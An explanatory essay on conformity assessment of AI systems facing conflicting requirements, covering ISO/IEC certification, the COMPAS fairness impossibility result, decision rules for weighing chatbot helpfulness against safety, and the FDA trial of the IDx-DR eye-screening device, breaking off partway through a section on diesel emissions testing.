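# Conformity assessment of AI systems that must satisfy competing requirements

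## What conformity assessment is and how requirements can conflict

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, service, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Electrical goods, lifts, medicines factories and testing laboratories all go through it, and the outcome is often a certificate. Governments use it to decide what may go on sale. Buyers use it because they cannot test everything themselves, and exporters use it to avoid repeating tests in countries that accept the result.

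Legislators, standards bodies and companies now apply conformity assessment to artificial intelligence too. Conflicting requirements are an old engineering problem that is acute in AI systems. A chatbot should answer people's questions but refuse to help someone poison a neighbour. A system that scores loan applicants should be accurate and treat different groups of applicants alike. Improving a system on one requirement can make it worse on another. Because a certificate is normally either granted or refused, somebody has to decide how well the system must meet each requirement.

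### Requirements, tests and certificates

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020). ISO and IEC are two international organisations that publish technical standards. They define conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", where a specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated. A requirement can be detailed (a smoke alarm must reach a certain loudness at three metres) or general (the alarm's instructions must be clear). The demonstration can also show that a requirement is not fulfilled.

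A smoke alarm shows how the main activities differ. In testing, a laboratory determines a characteristic of the alarm by a fixed procedure, such as filling a chamber with smoke and timing the response. In inspection, someone examines the alarm and determines whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirement is general, such as that the instructions be clear. In an audit, someone gathers information, for instance from the factory's records of faulty batches, and evaluates how far the requirements are met. Someone then reviews the results, decides whether they demonstrate conformity, and issues a statement. If the statement has to stay valid for years, the assessor repeats some of the work at intervals, which the standard calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the statement.

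Assessments also differ in who carries them out. In self-assessment, the maker assesses its own product, either directly or through a consultant it hires. A purchaser or another party with a user's interest in the product may do its own checks. Independent, or third-party, assessment comes from a body that neither supplies the product nor has a user's interest in it. Under ISO/IEC 17000, only a statement by such a body is a "certification", and a maker's own statement is a "declaration". The common phrase "self-certification" is therefore a contradiction in terms.

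Independent assessment costs money and takes time, and an outside assessor usually knows the product less well than the people who built it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists circumstances that favour third-party testing, including a high risk from non-compliance and a need for a factual basis for judging compliance.

The bodies that assess conformity must themselves be assessed. Accreditation is a formal statement that a certification body, laboratory or inspection body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes it as the last level of public control in the system. In one example, the AI company Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate for the way it manages AI. A private firm, Schellman Compliance,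 issued the certificate, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board had accredited Schellman. ISO co-wrote the underlying standard but took no part in the audit, because it does not certify anyone. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment*, applicants must find an external certification body.

### Certifying a product and certifying an organisation

Anthropic's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) covers a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation pursues its objectives. It does not certify the product itself.

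An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must adopt an AI policy, assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. It sets its own objectives for AI and its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and its designated management approves the residual risk, which is the risk left after protective measures. It may omit reference controls listed in an annex if it records a justification. The standard sets no pass mark for accuracy, fairness or safety, and its introduction states that the order of the requirements does not reflect their importance. One company could therefore favour helpfulness and another caution, and both could be certified if each had followed its process and kept the records.

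ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (42006, 2025) requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so that readers do not take it to cover more than it does. Certifiers may not advise their clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits. Auditors need at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI.

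By the second half of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA, a policy institute, calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark, but notes that it does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or freedom from bias in Gemini. A certificate is also limited by its scope, which for the one AWS announced in November 2024 was four named services. A surveillance audit a year later ended with no findings.

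Product certification assesses the product itself. *AI Certification*, by Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, matches each part of an AI system to a suitable activity. An assessor can inspect or test a dataset; inspect, validate or test a model; and audit the organisation. Certification of the complete system combines such activities and adds surveillance. Kuch and Kirmes argue that the general procedures already exist and that the gaps are in the measures and thresholds. Nobody has standardised how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, or at what point a model counts as robust.

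Kuch and Kirmes conclude that assessors must evaluate deep neural networks and other opaque models indirectly, and they call management-system certification the only trust anchor available. That seems too strong. A laboratory can test an opaque model by its behaviour, much as it tests a drug whose mechanism is uncertain. But it cannot say whether the result is good enough without an agreed threshold. When two requirements conflict, the threshold for one depends on how much of the other requirement people are willing to give up.

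### Three kinds of conflict

People use "trade-off" for three kinds of conflict that call for different responses from an assessor. In a logical conflict, no system can meet both requirements. For example, a company cannot keep every record for ten years and also delete every record after one. In a technical conflict, each requirement is achievable, but with the methods available, improving on one means doing worse on the other. In a practical conflict, a system could satisfy both requirements if its maker had more money, data or time. A developer with six months left may be able to test its chatbot thoroughly in English or thinly in thirty languages, but not thoroughly in all thirty. More staff or a narrower intended purpose (the use, context and users the provider specifies for the system) would remove that problem.

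The labels matter because a maker that ran out of budget has a reason to blame conflicting requirements, which sounds better. A regulator can make the opposite mistake and keep demanding effort where the requirements contradict each other, since contradictions are not always as visible as in the example of the records.

### The fairness impossibility result

The best-known hidden contradiction in AI assessment concerns fairness and came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both descriptions of the data were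 correct, and Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* why the two findings occur together.

Her argument rests on four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people in the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who do reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
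- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags by mistake.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. The PPV fixes how many wrong flags accompany each right one, namely (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

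This is an accounting identity, so it holds for any tool and for a human judge who sorts people into high and low risk. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 20% base rate |
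|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

In both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags as high-risk reoffend, and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the 50% group as in the 20% group. Equalising the false positive rates makes another measure unequal. If the false positive rate in the 20% group rises to 15% and the TPR stays at 0.6, the tool flags 120 people wrongly and 120 correctly in that group, so its PPV there falls to 50%. If the false positive rate in the 50% group instead falls to 3.75% and the PPV stays at 0.8, the tool can identify only 15% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% in the other group.

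Chouldechova reports reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Broward County data, which covered 6,150 people from these two groups scored in 2013 and 2014. By the formula, if PPV and TPR were equal for both groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The imbalance persisted at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that ProPublica's critics preferred.

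*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. It sets three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% are positive cases. The average score of positive cases must be the same in each group, and so must the average score of negative cases. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conflict therefore depends on the circumstances, but it is common because few predictors are perfect and few groups have identical base rates.

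A certifier can still, for example, set a tolerance instead of requiring equality. Suppose the rule allows each measure to differ between the groups by at most ten percentage points. The tool in the table fails because its false positive rates are 11.25 points apart. Suppose its maker then lowers the cut-off for the 20% group so that the tool flags 180 people there, 130 of them correctly. That group's TPR becomes 65%, its PPV 72% and its false positive rate 6.25%. Every gap is now under ten points and the tool passes, although it mislabels 20 more people than before.

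Tolerances cannot shrink indefinitely. At five percentage points, with the figures for the 50% group unchanged, the 20% group would need a false positive rate of at least 10%, which means at least 80 wrong flags. It would also need a PPV of at least 75%, which would then take at least 240 correct flags, but only 200 people in that group reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, as the permitted gaps approach zero, their three conditions can be met only when prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. A standard that sets tight tolerances for all the fairness measures may therefore be impossible to meet.

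The other option is to choose one criterion and explain why. The mathematics does not determine which one to choose, but the tool's use gives some guidance. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences than low-risk ones. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra length multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the rates in the table and twelve extra months for a high-risk label, non-reoffenders in the 50% group would serve 1.35 months more on average. This is a reason to prioritize equal false positive rates when a high-risk label leads to punishment. She notes that some risk tools are meant to direct help to high-risk people, and her analysis does not apply to those.

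### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

Most conflicts between requirements for AI systems are technical. In a hypothetical test, three chatbots give advice about household chemicals. Testers measure the percentage of ordinary questions each one answers well and the percentage of dangerous requests, such as how to produce a toxic gas, that it declines. System A scores 98 and 72. System B scores 82 on both. System C scores 70 and 95 because it refuses many harmless questions along with the dangerous ones, a fault known as over-refusal.

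None of the three designs is better than another on both requirements. If no achievable design is better than any of them on both, they lie on the Pareto front, the set of designs that can't be improved on one requirement without getting worse on another. Choosing between designs on the front is a value judgment that further testing will not settle.

Many real systems lie below the front. Suppose the maker of B had submitted an earlier version that scored 74 and 76. B scores higher on both requirements, so the maker could not justify the earlier version's weak safety score by pointing to usefulness. Before accepting that a trade-off explains a weak score, an assessor should check whether another known system does better on every requirement. Those requirements include cost, since a rival may cost ten times as much to run. Assessors also can't know the whole front, because they see only the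 systems that people have built so far. Better training methods push the front outwards, so a score that was excellent for its year can suggest carelessness in a system submitted two years later.

### Four decision rules

Certifiers and regulators mostly use four rules to turn results into a decision. The rules do not all lead to the same decisions about the three chatbots.

| System | Ordinary questions answered well | Dangerous requests declined | At least 80 on both? | Average | Place if safety comes first |
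|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 72 | No | 85 | 3 |
| B | 82 | 82 | Yes | 82 | 2 |
| C | 70 | 95 | No | 82.5 | 1 |

Under separate thresholds, each requirement has its own minimum and a system must meet them all. With both minimums at 80, only B passes. China's chatbot standard has this form, with limits on harmful answers and on refusals. The rule is easy to state and check, and it stops a maker from offsetting a safety failure with good performance elsewhere. But the result depends on where the minimums are set, since all three systems pass at 70 and none passes at 85. The rule also gives a maker no credit for exceeding the minimums.

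A composite score adds or averages the results, so strength on one requirement can offset weakness on another. A has the highest simple average, although it complies with more than a quarter of dangerous requests, and B has the lowest. The value judgement now lies in the choice of weights. If safety counts for 60% of the total, C leads with 85 and A drops to 82.4. B is the only system that clears both thresholds, but A or C scores higher whatever the weights. A weighted average can therefore never select B, and a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell why.

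A priority order applies the requirements one at a time, in order of importance. Under a strict order with safety first, C wins, and its poor record on ordinary questions would matter only if another system tied with it on safety. A softer version sets a minimum safety level and picks the most useful system that meets it. That system is B if the minimum is 80 and C if it is 90.

Under a documented balance, the maker chooses the trade-off and records the reasons, and the assessor reviews them. Any of the three systems could pass. The maker of A might sell only to trained cleaning staff and argue that they need full answers about hazardous mixtures, while the maker of C might point out that some of its users are children. The rule suits products whose uses differ too much for one set of numbers. ISO/IEC 42001 applies it to whole organisations, and the EU AI Act applies it to providers of high-risk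 systems. Its weakness is that the assessor may end up grading the paperwork, because a well-argued file for a badly chosen balance is hard to fail without an outside standard to compare it with.

All four rules require someone to set the minimums, the weights, the order or the acceptable reasons. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, argues that governments, rather than standards bodies, should decide what responsible AI should aim for, and should do so through legitimate public processes. Its contributors expect that without such direction, standards will either overreach or leave too much to individual companies. This is especially relevant when requirements conflict, because choosing a threshold of 80 instead of 85 is a policy decision, even though it looks like a technical detail. However, governments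 seldom have the expertise to choose the number, and the working group concedes that few people understand both AI and certification.

### Why conversational systems are harder to assess

The chatbot scores above are less certain than they look, because a chatbot is harder to test than a smoke alarm. A smoke alarm faces a narrow range of conditions, while people can type anything into a chatbot, so any test set is a small sample of the requests it will receive. If testers draw 1,000 requests at random from real use and find no harmful answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful answers in a million. Even that estimate may not hold for users who are trying to get harmful answers, since their requests don't resemble a random sample.

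Conversations also run over many turns. The system may decline a request at first but grant it after ten friendly exchanges, and the number of possible conversations grows too fast for anyone to test them all. Often there is no single right answer, so people or other AI models must grade the replies, and graders disagree about what counts as helpful or needlessly cautious. IBM also points out that a model's output can differ even when the input looks the same. If a prompt draws a harmful reply in one of every hundred attempts on average, a single test will miss it 99% of the time, and a hundred tests will all miss it more than a third of the time.

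After an assessment, developers update models, safety filters and hidden instructions, sometimes within weeks. An update that reduces harmful answers may increase refusals, and the earlier test results apply only to the version tested. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, identifies a tension between robustness and flexibility in certification across several industries. Retesting after every update would be slow and expensive, but a yearly surveillance visit can leave several versions unexamined. A chatbot certifier therefore has to specify which changes call for a new assessment, and which requirements to retest when a developer meant to improve only one.

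## An eye-screening device: two accuracy thresholds in one trial

A program that gives one of two answers about a set of photographs is much easier to test than a chatbot, but it can still face conflicting requirements. One such program, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR for sale in April 2018. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

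More than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight to diabetic retinopathy each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx, the device's Iowa manufacturer, wanted to move screening to the family doctor's office. A staff member there photographs each eye twice and sends the pictures to a server. If the pictures are clear enough, the doctor receives one of two results, according to the FDA announcement quoted in *Drug Discovery and Development*. A positive result means the patient has "more than mild" disease and should see an eye specialist, and a negative result means the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

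### How the cut-off trades one error for another

IDx-DR has separate detectors for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result. A developer chooses a cut-off to turn this kind of result into a yes or a no. The table shows the effect of moving the cut-off, using invented figures for a program that gives each of 400 people, 100 with the disease and 300 without it, a score from 0 to 100.

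| Cut-off score | People with the disease flagged | People without it flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95 of 100 | 75 of 300 | 95% | 75% |
| 50 | 87 of 100 | 27 of 300 | 87% | 91% |
| 70 | 70 of 100 | 9 of 300 | 70% | 97% |

Sensitivity is the true positive rate from the COMPAS example, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly clears. With a given program and camera, lowering the cut-off catches more disease but sends more healthy people to a specialist, so the developer has to choose how to balance the two. IDx fixed its cut-off before the trial.

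### The trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the United States enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Ordinary staff who had never photographed an eye operated the camera after four hours of training. IDx paid for the study, and the FDA advised on its design and statistics. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until it ended.

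After the device had produced its result, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for eye trials, classified the photographs by majority vote without seeing the device's results. They counted a patient as a case if either eye had moderate or worse retinopathy or a swollen central retina.

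This was a demanding reference standard, because the professional pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the ones the software analyzed. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study where the human readers and the software used the same pictures. Sensitivity was lower in the clinic, as Abràmoff and colleagues had expected.

Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a device result and a reference grade. The device flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the investigators recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and they had planned in advance to correct the specificity for this.

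Of the 25 cases the device missed, 24 were not severe enough to threaten sight, judging by the photographs. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

### The figures the device had to beat

In their abstract, Abràmoff and colleagues call 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity "superiority endpoints" and report that the device exceeded both. The FDA calls the same numbers "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces. In the paper's statistical section, however, the values to beat are 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity, while 85% and 82.5% are the performance the planners assumed when they calculated how many people to enrol.

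| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Value to beat | Planning assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The planned sample size supports the statistical section. The plan calls for 149 people with the disease, which is the number a standard calculation gives for an 85% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 75% when the true sensitivity is 85%.

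The distinction matters for sensitivity. A confidence interval shows which true values are reasonably compatible with the data, and to beat a threshold the whole interval has to lie above it. The sensitivity interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial showed that the device's true sensitivity exceeds 75%, but not that it exceeds 85%. IDx-DR would have failed if 85% had been the value to beat. For a device with a true sensitivity of 87.2% to have the same chance of beating 85%, a trial would need more than 2,200 people with the disease, about eleven times as many as this one had. The specificity interval lies above both candidate figures. According to the plan, the higher pair also came partly from "pre-specified regulatory requirements", so the FDA may have wanted the point estimates to reach those figures, and they did.

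A program can look more accurate by rejecting difficult pictures, so the share of usable images serves as another requirement. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 people who had a reference grade, or 96.1% (95% confidence interval 94.6–97.3%). The company's target, in its plan for testing how well novices could use the system, was 80%. Ten of the 33 people without a result had the disease. Under the device's label, doctors are to retest or refer such patients. If all 33 count as referrals, sensitivity is 88.0% and specificity 86.3%, so rejecting pictures did little to inflate the measured accuracy.

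Another 40 people had no complete reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues tested a worst case in which the device was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 76.7%, just above the value the device had to beat.

### Passing every threshold at once

The trial counted as a success only if the device beat both values, which is the separate-thresholds rule. Each comparison allowed a 2.5% risk of passing a device that only equalled the threshold. Adding thresholds does not raise that risk, because a device with a true sensitivity of 75% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing on sensitivity and must still pass on specificity. The risk does rise with more measures when success on any one of them is enough. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance written for drug trials, gives the risk of at least one false success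 as about 22% for ten independent measures.

Requiring a device to pass every test makes a good device more likely to fail. With the trial's final sample sizes, a device with a true sensitivity of 85% and a true specificity of 82.5% had a 93% chance of passing on sensitivity and an 87% chance on specificity. The two results come from different patients, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent and multiply the chances. The device therefore had a 0.93 × 0.87, or about 81%, chance of passing both tests, and roughly a one in five chance of failing through bad luck.

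A compliant system's chance of passing every test falls quickly as the number of requirements grows. If it passes each of ten independent tests 90% of the time, it passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. This probability is higher when results tend to rise and fall together, as they may when several measures come from the same test cases. It can be lower when a result that is high by chance on one measure tends to come with a low result on another.

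For a drug trial that must succeed on every measure, the FDA rejects relaxing the standard of proof for each one, because it considers them all critical. It recommends larger trials instead. A compliant system needs about a 99% chance of passing each of ten independent tests to have a 90% chance of passing them all. For a sensitivity test like the one here, raising the chance of passing from 90% to 99% would mean finding about 280 people with the disease instead of 170.

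A developer can also design the product to exceed the minimum by some margin. This is harder when requirements conflict, because moving the cut-off to gain margin on sensitivity reduces the margin on specificity. IDx-DR had a margin on both, with estimated sensitivity 12 percentage points and estimated specificity 13 points above the values they had to beat.

### Results by sex, race and ethnicity

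The pass marks applied to the whole group of participants, with no separate minimum for women, men or any racial or ethnic group. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity or specificity. The only significant effect was higher specificity in people over 65.

They also argue that the software's design lowers the risk of racial bias, because bleeding and fatty deposits in the retina indicate the disease in patients of every background. The argument is plausible for diagnosis, but it does not cover differences in how easily the camera captures a usable picture.

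With 198 cases, the trial could detect only large gaps in sensitivity between groups. The paper does not break the cases down by race, but if the disease was equally common in every group, about 126 of the people who had it were white, 56 were Black and three were Asian. With those numbers, the trial would miss a true ten-point gap in sensitivity between white and Black patients more than half the time, and would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 17 points. It would have the same chance of detecting a gap of about 14 points between men and women. It could show almost nothing about sensitivity for Asian patients. The trial was better at detecting gaps in specificity, and would probably have detected a difference of 8 or 9 points between Black and white participants.

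The accuracy figures exclude people who lacked either a device result or a reference grade. Among participants who completed the procedures, 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) were excluded for this reason, compared with 34 of 557 white participants (6%). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the people they analysed and those they could not, but comparing these two rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.001. The device may not have caused the difference, because the published counts do not separate pictures that the software rejected from grades that the reading centre could not supply.

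### Special controls

IDx-DR was a new type of device, so the FDA had to decide both whether to allow it and what rules would apply to its type. The FDA placed the type in the middle of its three risk classes and attached "special controls", conditions that every later device of that type must also meet. These controls appear in *Title 21* of the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

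The manufacturer must base its software documentation on a hazard analysis and have a process for managing security weaknesses. It must evaluate sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, under the conditions in which people will use the device, and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. IDx measured this variation by having three operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras. The device gave the same answer every time for 23 people, and one answer in ten differed for the other person. The manufacturer must also provide training and test whether it works. The label must include the trial results and a warning that the device does not screen for other diseases.

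Another control requires the manufacturer to have a protocol that defines what level of technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, such a change requires a new submission to the FDA before the updated version goes on sale.

The controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The thresholds of 75% and 77.5% applied to one trial, and each new manufacturer has to discuss its own with the FDA. The agency has since cleared devices from Eyenuk and AEYE Health as substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to its *Total Product Life Cycle* database. IDx-DR's results therefore probably serve as an informal benchmark, though they are not a legal threshold.

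### Weighing benefit against risk

Even though the device beat both accuracy thresholds, IDx could not sell it until the FDA judged that its probable health benefits outweighed its probable risks. A chatbot maker that sought authorisation by the same route would face the same judgement.

Under the FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), reviewers consider the size, likelihood and duration of benefits and harms, the consequences of false positives and false negatives, and the uncertainty of the evidence. They also consider the alternatives, how much risk patients will accept, and whether training or warnings can reduce the harm. The guidance includes a worksheet for recording the reasoning, but no formula for combining the factors.

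The FDA treated IDx-DR's two kinds of error very differently. A missed case could delay treatment, which the agency called the principal risk but considered acceptable because the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch it, and because patients should be seeing an eye specialist anyway. The agency saw no significant risk in a false alarm, which leads to an examination that people with diabetes are supposed to have every year. The device also compared well with standard examinations by eye specialists, which caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite.

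Similar accuracy can lead to a different decision. The same guidance describes a hypothetical blood test that helps doctors decide which women with a suspicious mammogram need a biopsy. With a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 75%, it would spare 225 of 400 women an unnecessary biopsy and miss three cancers. The FDA says it might refuse this test, probably after consulting an advisory panel, because nobody has established how many avoided biopsies justify one missed cancer. IDx-DR missed a much larger share of cases, but a missed case of moderate retinopathy is usually less serious than a missed cancer.

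Fixed thresholds cannot make that distinction unless they are set separately for each use, but they let a company know in advance what it must achieve. A benefit-risk judgement is harder to predict, and the FDA acknowledges that its weighting of the factors for one type of device may change as alternatives appear. Combining the two in the IDx-DR decision was sensible, because the thresholds guarded against a plainly inaccurate device and the wider judgement took account of the consequences. But the FDA left the most important value judgement implicit, since it never stated how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. The trial produced 65 false alarms and 25 missed cases, and the submission included no information about what patients thought of such a balance.

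### Performance in use

Results from later studies vary widely, partly because researchers defined disease differently. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), specialists graded patients on two scales. The device's sensitivity was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other, with specificities of 84% and 86%. The device would therefore meet a minimum sensitivity of 75% on the first scale but not on the second.

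*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) reports the opposite imbalance. Measured against Polish and Indian graders, IDx-DR caught 141 of 142 patients who needed referral, but it also flagged 191 of the 616 who did not. Its specificity was about 69%, well below the threshold it had to exceed in the American trial. An eye clinic with long waiting lists might struggle to handle that many false alarms.

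The share of usable images can fall even further. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues tested the device on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021 (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026). Only 63.4% received a result. The staff used no eye drops to widen the pupils and could not retake pictures that the software had rejected. Staff in the American trial could do both, and 64.7% of its participants had completed the photographs at the first attempt. Retakes and drops probably account for much of the difference between 63.4% and the American trial's 96.1%. With practice, one medical student also reduced the share of patients with unusable pictures from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth.

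Among the German patients who received a result, the device rated the disease more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41.0% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. These figures are not rates of wrong referral, because the European version grades disease on four levels and a step from "none" to "mild" would not trigger a referral. The study also included children and people with known eye disease, whom the American authorisation does not cover.

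The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). The FDA database lists one adverse-event report for this type of device, from 2025, concerning glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The lack of other reports is weak evidence of safety, since a patient who wrongly receives a negative result has no reason to report it.

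Detection protects sight only if the patient then sees a specialist. Reported follow-up rates after eye screening at the point of care range from 30% to 75%, according to *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (2026). In one American study covered by *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), 35.5% of patients in a programme using IDx-DR attended follow-up within three months, against 12% in a comparison group. The study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If patients whose disease is detected attend at the same 35.5% rate, screening with a device that has 87% sensitivity would lead to about 31% of all screened patients with the disease seeing a specialist within three months.

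## Diesel cars: approval tests for emissions and fuel use

The clinics that tested IDx-DR were much like the ones that would later use it. Approval tests for cars used to be less like ordinary driving. Until 2017, a new European model had to meet its exhaust limits only in a laboratory, and American rules for cars also relied on laboratory tests. Volkswagen exploited the difference between laboratory and road conditions to avoid a compromise its engineers would otherwise have had to make.

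### Type approval

Testing every car would cost too much, so regulators approve cars by type. The manufacturer runs a full set of tests on a representative vehicle, and if it passes, the approval covers every car of that type. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), vehicles belong to one type only if they share every characteristic that noticeably affects exhaust emissions, such as the kind and order of their exhaust-cleaning devices. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a similar system, in which carmakers do much of the testing themselves.

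Type approval relies on the cars on sale matching the one that passed. Authorities check this on new cars at the factory (conformity of production) and on cars already in use (in-service conformity). Factory checks can reveal a badly made catalyst, but not a flaw that the designers built into every car, including the approved one.

For the emissions test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The main US schedule lasts 31 minutes, covers 18 kilometres and never exceeds 91 km/h. A fixed schedule makes results repeatable and comparable, but it means designers know in advance what the car will have to do.

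Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe the American limits of the time, which combined two decision rules. Each car had to meet a separate limit for each pollutant. The manufacturer could choose among eight sets of limits for each model, as long as nitrogen oxides averaged no more than 0.07 grams per mile over all the cars it sold, so the rule for its whole range worked like a composite score.

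Laboratory tests also measured fuel economy, but they produced a figure for buyers instead of a pass or fail. The window sticker showed an average weighted 55% for city driving and 45% for highway driving.

### What a cleaner diesel costs

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. They form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in the heat of the engine. Hot combustion also tends to use fuel efficiently and leave less soot. Engineers can reduce NOx by feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders to cool combustion, but the engine then produces more soot and may lose power or burn more fuel.

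Devices in the exhaust pipe ease this conflict but can use extra fuel or fluid. A particulate filter catches soot but must burn it off from time to time, which usually takes extra fuel. A NOx trap stores the gases until the engine clears it with a short burst of fuel-rich exhaust. Another system sprays a urea solution into the exhaust so that a catalyst can turn NOx into nitrogen and water. Removing more NOx uses more solution, so the driver must refill the tank sooner or the manufacturer must fit a larger one. The urea system also works poorly in the cool exhaust of slow city traffic.

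The soot filter and the NOx trap can interfere with each other. In one car, Thompson and colleagues measured 19% to 90% more NOx while the filter was burning off soot. They suspected that the burn-off kept the exhaust short of fuel for so long that the NOx trap could not clear itself and overflowed.

Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the same research group, says engineers must balance emissions against running costs, engine cost and warranty claims. The conflict is therefore partly technical and partly practical, since a manufacturer willing to pay for a bigger catalyst or fluid tank could reduce it.

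### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, gave West Virginia University a contract worth about $69,000 to measure what diesel cars emitted in normal American driving. Thompson and colleagues obtained three recent models, two from rental agencies and one from a private owner, and checked them for faults. They put a portable measuring system in each car and drove five routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres.

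| Car | Engine and NOx control | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 litres, NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 2.0 litres, urea | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | 3.0 litres, urea | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain route | Not tested |

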